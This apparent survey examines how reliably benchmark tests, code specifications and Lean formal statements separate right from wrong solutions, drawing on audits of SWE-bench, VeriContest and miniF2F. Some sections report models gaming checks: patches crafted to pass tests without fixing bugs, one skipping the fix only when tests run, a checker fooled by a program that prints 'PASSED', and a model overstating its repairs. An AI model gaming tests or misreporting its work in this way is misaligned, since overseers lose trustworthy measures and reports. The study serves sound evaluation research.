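The best way to test a suite is to run it on programs known to be right or wrong. Two teams did this for several of the same suites. Zhou and colleagues used human submissions to 7,538 problems, and half of the submissions were right. The columns for Shi and colleagues cover 1,000 problems that each have a single right output, and show results after the team removed illegal inputs from every suite. TACO is an older dataset in which a model wrote the inputs directly.

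| Suite | Wrong programs accepted (Zhou and colleagues) | Right programs rejected (Zhou and colleagues) | Wrong programs accepted (Shi and colleagues) | Right programs rejected (Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 23.7% | 1.0% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 16.3% | 3.5% |
| HardTests (He and colleagues) | 12.1% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 1.7% |
| CodeContests+ (Wang and colleagues) | 8.6% | 31.6% | 14.3% | 4.0% |
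| AutoCode (Zhou and colleagues) | 3.7% | 14.1% | not tested | not tested |
| CodeContests++ (Shi and colleagues) | not tested | not tested | 3.7% | 4.1% |

CodeContests looks strict in one comparison and lenient in the other, probably in large part because of illegal inputs. These inputs make right programs fail, and make wrong programs fail for reasons unrelated to their bugs. After Shi and colleagues removed them, CodeContests rejected hardly any right programs but accepted almost a quarter of the wrong ones. The two teams also used different problems and programs, so the difference has other causes too. Anyone who reports a suite's false-accept rate should therefore also report its false-reject rate and whether the inputs are legal.

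In each comparison, the suite that accepted the fewest wrong programs was the one built by the team running the comparison, so neither team was neutral. The official verdicts also come from finite tests. Shi and colleagues argue that some of the programs their suite rejected do have bugs, even though the official verdicts counted them as right.

On 720 recent Codeforces problems, Zhou and colleagues' method did much better, accepting 1.3% of the wrong programs and rejecting 1.2% of the right ones. For this test they used a newer model, GPT-5, and checked the suites on programs written by models. Still, 14.4% of the problems had at least one wrong verdict among their 33 programs. Leaving out any one of the three generator strategies (exhaustive, random and extreme, or designed to exceed the time limit) raised the false-accept rate by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the strategies overlap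 a good deal.

### Tests taken from real repositories

Benchmark makers can use the tests that come with real software projects instead of generating new ones. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problem reports that developers of open-source Python projects have already resolved. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a change to the code. The checker runs tests that should start passing after the fix and others that should still pass. The developers' fix, called the *reference patch*, acts as the oracle. But developers write such tests to confirm one particular change, so they may reject a different correct solution or accept a faulty one.

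False rejects were the main finding of OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that passed a review by three experts each. OpenAI re-examined the 138 that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers on each, and found material faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details that the report never mentioned. One task asked for type hints to appear in diagrams, but its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, so any solution that used another name failed.
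- In 18.8%, the tests checked additional features. One developer fix had resolved three separate reports, and the task described only one of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were faulty.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The reviewers disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and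 the agents in 4.1%.

Weak tests are easy to miss because they cause no failures. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, reports that weak tests were the most common fault. One task required that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. The audit relied at least partly on a language model's judgments, so its counts warrant some caution.

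In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. The 66% of tasks they repaired or discarded is far above OpenAI's 30% because it includes faults in the grading setup, which account for 247 of the 480. Many of those repairs changed only which tests a script ran. Another 141 tasks had tests that required something the instructions never stated. The team added the missing requirement to the instructions and had a second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or the reference patch, solve the task from the new text. They kept the new wording only if that solution passed.

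They also found that the original checker ran inside the same environment the model had just used. A script got full marks without changing any source code by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". The revised checker applies the patch to a fresh copy of the environment.

Dan and colleagues discarded nearly all the tasks they found whose tests were too weak, and wrote no new tests for the rest. Other tasks with weak tests probably remain. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) later asked a model to write wrong patches for 100 of the repaired tasks, and for 23 of them a wrong patch passed the tests.

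Rajan's main experiment covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 saw the problem report, the tests and the start of the reference patch, and tried to write patches that would pass without solving the problem. Rajan ran each passing patch and the reference patch on 6 to 12 further inputs to see whether they behaved differently. On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), a passing patch behaved differently from the reference patch. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced such a patch on 57.8% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. One patch checked whether the test functions were running and skipped the fix only for them.

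The definition of "wrong" as behaving differently from the reference patch is broad, because problem reports often leave some behaviour unspecified. If one counts only differences on inputs that the report describes, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. The tasks were also the first in the dataset's order and came from only two projects. With 49 tasks, the 95% interval around 22.4% runs from about 13% to 36%. The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, so Rajan recommends naming the attacker whenever reporting the rate. One experiment that Rajan cites, on the MBPP programming exercises, found that such gaps in the tests had almost no effect in training.

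These patches came from a model that was trying to cheat, but incorrect patches from ordinary attempts can also pass the tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified by covering code that the old tests missed and by writing tests against deliberately wrong patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches (19.8%) from the 30 top-ranked systems. In one task, the program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

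A patch can also pass the tests even though the project would reject it for other reasons. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes and could cite code quality as a reason for requesting revisions.

### Repairing weak tests

New tests can easily make a suite too strict. Before their main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, and they revised or removed those tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) therefore recommends measuring both how many correct alternative patches a strengthened suite still accepts and how many wrong patches it rejects.

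When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write repair tests, 61.9% of them failed on the reference patch, so they would have rejected a known good solution. Some of these failures may have been wrong predictions of the output, but research that Rajan cites found that mechanical errors, such as faulty setup code, cause most failures in a similar kind of test. Running each test on the reference patch first easily filters out the tests that fail on it. A test must also fail on the wrong patch it targets, and a language model was bad at judging whether it did. Running the tests could settle 61 of the model's claims that a test blocked a wrong patch, and 30 of those claims were wrong. The model reported seven tasks as repaired when only one was.

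Running each test on both patches answers these questions with little compute. Using that rule, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a set of training data. A test that meets both conditions can still reject other correct solutions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a stricter rule, under which a test must also pass on the original code and on every other accepted patch that reviewers consider correct. The 493 tests that met this rule rejected 264 of 484 false accepts, or 55%.

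Writing whole test suites is harder than fixing single gaps. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) scores model-written suites on sets of correct and incorrect patches, and according to Rajan, only 9.21% of the suites accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones. The rate on ordinary tasks would probably be higher, because the benchmark leaves out tasks whose bugs are easy to reproduce.

For new tasks, there is often no reference patch to check a generated test against. One can still require that the test fail on the unfixed code, since otherwise it isn't testing the problem. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) found that rejecting a patch because it failed such a test was right 82% of the time, but accepting a patch because it passed was right only 30% of the time. Passing is weaker evidence because a single generated test covers much less behaviour than an official suite.

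## Writing general specifications where tests are too weak

A test covers one input, while a specification covers all inputs and usually has two parts. The *precondition* is what the program may assume about its input, for example that a list is already sorted. The *postcondition* is what must be true of the output whenever the precondition holds.

Suppose the task is to sort a list of whole numbers. An obvious postcondition is that the output is in order. But a program that always returns the empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two numbers out of order. Requiring every number in the output to come from the input doesn't help, since the empty list meets that condition too. The gap closes once the output must also be a rearrangement of the input:

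```
def acceptable(xs, out):
    in_order = all(out[i] <= out[i+1] for i in range(len(out) - 1))
    rearranged = Counter(out) == Counter(xs)
    return in_order and rearranged
```

`Counter` counts how often each value occurs, so a program can't pass by dropping repeated numbers. For the input [3, 1, 3], the output [1, 3] fails and only [1, 3, 3] passes. The condition doesn't limit running time, so a program that tries every possible ordering until one is sorted would also pass.

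Lahiri calls translating informal wishes into checkable conditions *intent formalization*, and describes a range of forms it can take. The range starts with single tests, such as "sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]". Code contracts come next, and are conditions like those above that the program evaluates as it runs. They apply to every input the program meets, but catch a mistake only when an input triggers it. Logical contracts state the conditions in a language such as Dafny or Verus, whose *verifier* tries to prove that the code meets them on every input the precondition allows. The range ends with specifications so complete that a compiler generates the program from them. One system Lahiri describes has produced programs for reading 20 standard network formats this way.

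Contracts can catch mistakes that a project's developers missed. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects, postconditions written by language models caught one bug in eight.

### Specifications that are too strict or too loose

A postcondition can be too strict and reject right outputs, or too loose and accept wrong ones. A precondition can also be too strict or too loose, but with the opposite consequences. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), an environment for testing how well models write specifications, uses the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is absent.

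| Fault | Example | Effect on solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | the list must not contain repeats | a program that mishandles repeats passes |
| Precondition too loose | the list need not be sorted | a correct program that relies on sorting fails |
| Postcondition too strict | −1 is not an allowed output | a correct program fails when the number is absent |
| Postcondition too loose | any position of the number will do | a program that returns the last position passes |

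In *Verus-SpecGym*, "unsound" describes a specification that accepts wrong outputs, the reverse of Lahiri's usage.

Loose postconditions are easy to overlook. Lahiri cites a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and the result to have no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it. The fix was to replace "if an element is in the result, it is in both lists" with "an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists".

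### Testing the specification itself

You can test a specification before writing a program for it. It should accept a correct input-output pair and reject the same input with a deliberately wrong output. For sorting, it should accept [3, 1, 2] with [1, 2, 3] and reject [3, 1, 2] with the empty list. Testing the first version of the postcondition on that wrong pair would have exposed its flaw.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems, each with a specification, a Rust program and a proof that Verus accepts. They generated an average of 246 right pairs and 2,255 wrong pairs per problem. Many of the wrong outputs came from mutants of the correct program, including model-written versions that failed some but not all of the right pairs. They made the rest by altering correct outputs directly, for example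 by adding one to a number or reversing a list.

They then translated the postconditions into programs that could run on these pairs. The translation worked for 854 of the 1,006 problems, and the wrong pairs exposed 60 postconditions that were too loose, even though experts had already reviewed the specifications. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition did not require each position to be −1 or at least 0, so it accepted [−9, −8]. Human reviewers checked the other 152 postconditions and found 13 more that were too loose. Counting the errors found in earlier reviews and in preconditions, the team corrected 132 specifications, or 13.1% of the benchmark.

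An altered output is certainly wrong only if the task has a single right output. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) assumes a single right output and searches for any other output that the specification accepts. For tasks with several right outputs, Lahiri recommends reporting the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects, without expecting it to reach 100%. *SpecRL* (2026) uses a similar share as a reward for training models to write specifications. Even a high share reflects only the wrong outputs that someone tried. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that rejecting a broken program's output shows only that the specification rules out at least one wrong output.

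Testing is still necessary, because a verifier can't detect a loose specification. When Xie and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a complete verified solution to the first-and-last-position problem, it wrote a correct program but proved only that the result had two elements. Verus accepted the proof, but it would also have accepted one for a program that always returned [0, 0]. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one model writes the specification and another writes the program. The second model can satisfy the verifier by having its program call the specification's definition of a right answer, so passing verification doesn't show that the two models understood the rules in the same way. The researchers searched the programs for such calls and removed those cases from the results.

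### Which part is hardest for models

Xie and colleagues also tested models on the specification, the code and the proof separately. In the proof task, the model receives the correct code and specification. In the last task, it has only the problem description and must produce all three. These are the shares of problems solved at the first attempt:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
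|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 97.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| Specification | 57.2% | 27.2% | 22.6% |
| Proof | 13.8% | 12.5% | 12.9% |
| All three | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

Proofs were the hardest part when a model had one attempt and no feedback. GPT-5.5 reached 48.5% on a sample of 200 problems when it could read the verifier's error messages and revise its proof up to ten times.

Newer models do far better. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark's programs and specifications into Lean. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 then proved all 1,325 theorems from the 1,007 problems in the version they used, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. The researchers' company makes the verifier, but Lean's kernel checked every proof. They also tried the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Opus 5.5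 solved 49 of them with up to ten attempts each, though the reference proofs were public and the model may have seen them.

Specifications are therefore the more likely bottleneck, but for small problems they may not remain one for long. Of GPT-5.5's failed specifications, 72.3% had syntax errors, so only about 12% of all its specifications had valid syntax but didn't match the reference. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) had a model write Lean specifications for 187 short programming tasks, and Lean proved 180 of them (96.3%) equivalent to specifications written by people. Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

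### Using specifications to find wrong tests

Biyani and Dvijotham's SpecGuard applies specifications to larger software projects. It looks for tests that contradict the issue, the report describing what the program should do. A coding agent may cheat to pass such tests, so SpecGuard examines the task before the agent starts work.

For each of 349 SWE-bench tasks, Biyani and Dvijotham altered a test so that it contradicted the issue. One issue asks Django, a web framework, to print years with four digits, so year 1 should appear as 0001. The altered test expects 001. The system handles the task in steps:

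1. One agent reads the issue and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean specification that can run. Here it pads the year with zeros to four digits.
2. A second agent copies the test's requirement into Lean, without judging whether it is right.
3. A third agent writes a connector, which turns the test's setup into an input for the specification.
4. Lean runs the specification on that input and compares the result with what the test expects. Here "0001" differs from "001", and the kernel checks a proof that the two disagree.

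If the connector can't represent the test, the system returns "inconclusive". The researchers compared the system with a judge that takes the majority of five verdicts from a language model with access to the code and tests. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Outcome | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Altered test detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Altered test declared consistent | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Altered test left inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
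| Original test wrongly reported as a conflict | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard wrongly cleared far fewer tasks than the judge, though it didn't find more conflicts. It produced a Lean proof for 51.1% of the altered tasks; its other detections came from running the specification without a complete proof. Claude Fable 5 detected the most conflicts, 72.8%, with proofs for 49.6%.

False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where few tests contradict their issues. If one task in twenty had such a test, a 57.0% detection rate and a 6.0% false alarm rate would mean that only about a third of the reported conflicts were real. Treating inconclusive cases as suspect would catch about 92% of the altered tasks, but would also flag about 24% of the unaltered ones.

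Using Lean didn't make conflicts easier to find. SpecGuard, which uses Lean, detected 73.9% of conflicts, and a version with a Python specification detected 74.8% when both could see the original and altered tests. The benefit of Lean is that other people can recheck the verdict without trusting the model. The proof is easy because Lean only has to evaluate a program on a few concrete values, but the specification, the copied test and the connector may still not match their sources.

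Biyani and Dvijotham examined the causes of 99 wrong verdicts. The connector caused 69% of them, the specification 20% and the copying of the test 8%. None came from Lean's proof checking. Connectors are difficult because the specification and the test are written separately and may describe the same behaviour in different terms. Tests that depended on data stored in the project had the highest rate of wrong verdicts, 27.4%.

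A correct verdict can also come from a bad proof. Of 60 proofs behind correct verdicts, a reviewer judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. In one spurious case, the altered test expected the program to raise an error, but the specification had no way to represent errors. The connector returned "false", so the proof would have succeeded whatever the test expected.

The altered tests are artificial, so Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub projects. The system reported nine of them, eight with Lean proofs. It wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on the other twelve. Since all 22 were real conflicts, this trial can't measure false alarms.

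Some of the inconclusive results were correct, because in 51 of the 349 tasks the altered test checked behaviour that the issue didn't describe. For example, one issue was about stacking matrices, but the altered test checked a matrix multiplication. A specification based only on that issue can't determine what the product should be. Yet the system produced proofs in 32.0% of its runs on these 51 tasks. The missing requirement in those runs must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the existing code or the model's own assumptions.

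### When the request is incomplete

Users often leave out details that a specification needs. Lahiri's example is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Writing a postcondition that allows only one result means choosing an interpretation for the user. If the postcondition allows both, it accepts a wrong answer unless the user would be happy with either.

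Models can help find such questions. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, models write the same requirement in several formal languages, and disagreements between the versions can reveal a second plausible reading. But only the user, or whoever wrote the requirement, can say which reading is right.

Users can sometimes clarify what they want with little effort. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they differ. If the request is to find the elements shared by two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers "no" rules out every program that keeps repeats, without reading any code. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about whether AI-written code was right rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small, used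 short benchmark problems, and did not measure how well developers could specify a larger system.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests clarification on larger projects. Its 100 tasks come from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, a language model that has the full requirements. The agent then writes the software without further help, and succeeds only if every acceptance test passes.

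| Information available to the agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, with questions to the client | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions closed about 62% of the gap between the incomplete request and the full requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and about 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, passed 67% of the tasks after asking. Part of the gain probably came from learning details that the tests rely on, such as how to start the program and the format of its output. An agent can't guess these, however well it understands the client's business.

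A simulated client is also easier to question than a real one. It already has a complete and consistent set of requirements, and a second model checks its replies before the agent sees them. A real client may not have decided yet, or may answer carelessly. Agents also sometimes misunderstand the answers. When Li and colleagues later questioned agents about requirements that the client had fully explained, the agents got about 2.8% to 6.4% of them wrong.

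Benchmark makers often can't ask the person who wrote the original request. They can loosen the specification or tests to accept every reasonable reading, discard the task, or add the missing requirement to its text, as Dan and colleagues did for SWE-Bench Pro. Adding the requirement prevents false rejects, but the solver no longer has to notice that it was missing.

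## Writing a problem as a formal statement in Lean

A formal statement does for a theorem what a specification does for a program. Its writer has to spell out many things that mathematicians take for granted. A problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad illustrates most of this work. The task is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is coloured red, there are at least 1991 red points. CombiBench includes this problem, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that its first Lean version was false.

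### From the problem to the statement

The writer starts by giving each object a *type*, such as natural number, real number or set. A point in the plane can be represented as a pair of real numbers, which has the type `ℝ × ℝ`. The 997 points can be represented as a function `p` that takes an index from 0 to 996 and returns a point.

The choice of type can change what a statement means. In Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, the distance between two points in `ℝ × ℝ` is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) are 1 apart instead of √2. Midpoints don't depend on distance, so pairs work here. A problem about circles needs another type, `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2)`.

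Next, the writer finds each concept in Mathlib or defines it. Mathlib has midpoints but no red points, so the statement needs a definition:

```
def redPoints (p : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ) : Set (ℝ × ℝ) :=
  {m | ∃ i j : Fin 997, i ≠ j ∧ m = midpoint ℝ (p i) (p j)}
```

The condition `i ≠ j`, which CombiBench's first version lacked, stops a point from counting as the midpoint of itself and itself. Without it, if the points are distinct, there would always be at least 1993 red points, so the target of 1991 would be slightly too low.

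Then come the assumptions, including those that the text leaves unsaid. The problem never says that the 997 points are different, because no reader would imagine otherwise. CombiBench's first version left this out too. If all the points coincide there is only one red point, so the theorem was false. The corrected statement is:

```
theorem red_points (p : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ)
    (distinct : Function.Injective p) :
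    1991 ≤ (redPoints p).ncard
```

`Function.Injective p` means that different indices give different points, and `ncard` counts the members of a set. The last line is the conclusion, which has to contain everything the problem asks for.

Finally, the writer compiles the statement with a placeholder, usually `sorry`, where the proof would go. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, because Lean lets later proofs cite a theorem that ends in `sorry` as if it were proved. They also recommend turning off `autoImplicit`, a feature that can treat a mistyped name as a new variable and let the file compile with the wrong meaning.

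### Repairing the statement from error messages

If the statement doesn't compile, the writer changes it and tries again. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps a model. The study asked GPT-5.2 to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. It accepted a translation if it compiled and two model judges both graded its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. Without tools, 54 translations compiled and the judges accepted 45. When the model could read Lean's error messages and revise, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127.

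The number of translations that compiled but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. Lean's messages concern types, names and syntax, so a model can remove a message by changing what the theorem claims. Letting the model also look up names and definitions in Mathlib reduced the 76 to 57, but the judges accepted only five more translations. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but failed the judges in a version of the system with more tools, and a majority of reviewers confirmed 54 as errors.

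One of the confirmed errors involves a textbook exercise that asks for a proof that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. The exercise is about invertible matrices, but the model's statement allowed any square matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every assumption but doesn't contain the identity.

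### Specialised and general models

Specialised autoformalizers are usually small models fine-tuned on pairs of informal and formal statements. Such pairs are scarce, so developers often have a model describe existing Lean theorems in English. Weng and colleagues explain that translating in this direction is easier because a formal statement contains everything needed to write the informal one, which is not always true in reverse. The Herald dataset contains 580,000 statements made from Mathlib in this way. Some developers then continue with reinforcement learning, using a critic model's assessment of each translation as the reward.

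On Zhang and colleagues' textbook statements, general models now do much better than specialised ones:

| System | Translations accepted |
|---|---|
| Two models trained mainly to prove theorems | 4.6–6.2% |
| Three specialised autoformalizers | 10.1–13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 19.8–27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting model | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 83.3% each |

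The theorem provers did badly partly because they often wrote proofs, or no usable statement, when asked for only a statement. In the last row, GPT-5.2 was the only judge. A later review by two newer models found real translation errors in only 4 of the 54 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, so 83.3% may be too low. But nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

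The remaining errors can be subtle. One textbook theorem gives a formula for the number of abelian groups with n elements, counting two groups as the same if they differ only in the names of their elements. Claude Opus 5.5's formal statement let each group have its own multiplication, but used Lean's built-in multiplication for all of them when checking whether two groups were the same. All the groups then counted as one, so the statement meant that the formula always gives 1, which is wrong for n = 4, where there are 2 groups.

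### How errors change the theorem

In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 2,000 mismatched pairs and sorted the errors into 28 kinds, covering mathematical meaning, constraints on variables, and Lean's behaviour. This classification helps people repair a statement, but anyone using the statement to test provers needs to know whether the error made the theorem easier, unprovable or just different.

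Mistakenly adding an assumption or weakening the conclusion can make a theorem easier to prove, while dropping an assumption or strengthening the conclusion may make it false. Errors in a program's precondition and postcondition have similar effects.

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing assumption | no `Function.Injective p` for the 997 points | unprovable |
| Dropped part | `0 ≤ S`, where the problem also asks when S is 0 | easier |
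| Swapped quantifiers | `∀ y, ∃ x, f y ≤ f x` in place of `∃ x, ∀ y, f y ≤ f x` | trivial |
| Wrong domain | `(n : ℕ)`, which includes 0, for "n is a positive integer" | varies |
| Wrong library concept | distance on `ℝ × ℝ` for ordinary distance | different |
| Vacuous assumptions | `(h : n < 0)` for a natural number n | trivial |

Some versions of miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition and school problems, omit part of a 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. The problem is to prove that a certain expression in the sides of a triangle is never negative, and to find when it equals zero. These versions contain only the inequality. A corrected version adds that the expression is zero exactly when all three sides are equal.

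A wrong domain can have several effects in the same problem. FormalMath, a set of 5,560 Lean problems, includes one about a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides a_n. The Lean version is:

```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n
```

Here n can be 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum for n = 0 is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The assumption therefore includes the claim 0 = 1, which makes the statement vacuous. Both the assumption and the conclusion need to be restricted to positive n. If only the assumption is restricted, the theorem is false, because the conclusion still requires 0 to divide a₀. That holds only if a₀ is 0, which nothing guarantees.

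Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that leaving out content typically makes a problem easier, which is true of part of the conclusion but not of an assumption, since dropping an assumption leaves the prover with less to work with. Their main example of a missing assumption is harmless. It is a linear algebra exercise about a finite-dimensional vector space, and the Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". The proof needs a subspace that complements a given one, and such a subspace exists in every vector space. The Lean theorem is therefore more general but still true, and any proof of it also proves the exercise.

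An error can also weaken one condition in a theorem and make the theorem false. A complex analysis textbook states that a function g has a logarithm on a region exactly when g is never zero there and turns every loop in the region into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. In the GPT-5.2 agent's translation, the second condition only required that some shrinkable loop exist, which is always true because a loop that stays at one point qualifies. The translated theorem then implies that every function that is never zero has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane without its origin.

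### Lean's arithmetic conventions

Lean requires a function to return a value for every input of its type. Mathlib assigns a value, usually a convenient one such as 0, to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined.

| Expression | Value in Lean |
|---|---|
| `3 - 5` in the natural numbers | 0 |
| `7 / 2` in the natural numbers | 3 |
| `x / 0` in the real numbers | 0 |
| `Real.sqrt (-4)` | 0 |
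| `Real.log (-x)` | the same as `Real.log x` |

These conventions are harmless when a statement excludes the inputs they affect. Otherwise, they can make a false claim provable or a true one unprovable. In mathematics no real x satisfies 1/x = 0, but in Lean `∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0` is provable by taking x = 0. Conversely, a textbook might state x/x = 1 and expect readers to exclude zero, but `∀ x : ℝ, x / x = 1` is false in Lean because 0/0 is 0.

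Another FormalMath problem defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole a and b. The answer is that M is a proper subset of N, since N is 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and M is the same list without the 1. The Lean version does the arithmetic in the natural numbers, where b² − 4b is 0 for every b from 1 to 4, so the first four values of b all give 5. Lean's N is therefore 5, 10, 17 and so on, which leaves out the 2 in M and makes the theorem false. Doing the subtraction in the integers fixes this.

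Lean can also parse an unbracketed formula differently from how a person would read it. The statement about odd numbers in the first section puts brackets around `(2 * i + 1)`. Without them, Lean would sum the terms `2 * i` and add 1 once to the total. The left-hand side would become n² − n + 1, which equals n² only for n = 1. Lean also normally takes the exponent in `x ^ (1 / 2)` to be a natural number, so 1/2 rounds down to 0 and the expression equals 1 for every x instead of the intended square root.

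### The extreme value theorem in three versions

The extreme value theorem says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three Lean versions. This one is faithful:

```
theorem evt_A {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
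    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The last line means that some point x in K has a value at least as large as the value at every point y in K.

The next version leaves out `hne`, the assumption that K is not empty:

```
theorem evt_B {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The empty set is compact, and every function is continuous on it, but it has no point x at which a maximum could occur. The theorem is therefore false, and every prover fails. A translator who follows the English sentence as closely as possible will still produce this version, because the sentence leaves out the condition that the set is non-empty.

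The third version keeps all the assumptions but swaps the quantifiers in the last line:

```
theorem evt_C {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Now x may depend on y, so a prover can choose x = y, and f(y) ≤ f(y) always holds. The proof takes one line and uses neither compactness nor continuity, so the claim holds for any function on any set, including functions with no maximum.

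All three versions compile, so compiling doesn't identify the faithful one. Running a prover doesn't either, because A and C both have proofs. A failed attempt on B wouldn't show that B is false, since provers also fail on true theorems that are hard.

### Problems that ask for an answer

A problem such as "find all real x with x² = 4" isn't yet a theorem, because it makes no claim. One solution is to leave a slot for the answer and require a proof that it is right:

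```
def answer : Set ℝ := sorry
theorem solve : {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} = answer := sorry
```

The intended answer is {−2, 2}. But a solver can copy the condition into the slot:

```
def answer : Set ℝ := {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4}
theorem solve : {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} = answer := rfl
```

Lean correctly accepts the proof `rfl`, because the set of all x with x² = 4 equals itself by definition. This is still a false accept for the original task, because the solver has only copied the condition instead of solving it. The copied condition and {−2, 2} describe the same set, so Lean can't distinguish the two answers by their meaning. Any rule about what counts as an answer therefore has to come from outside the logic.

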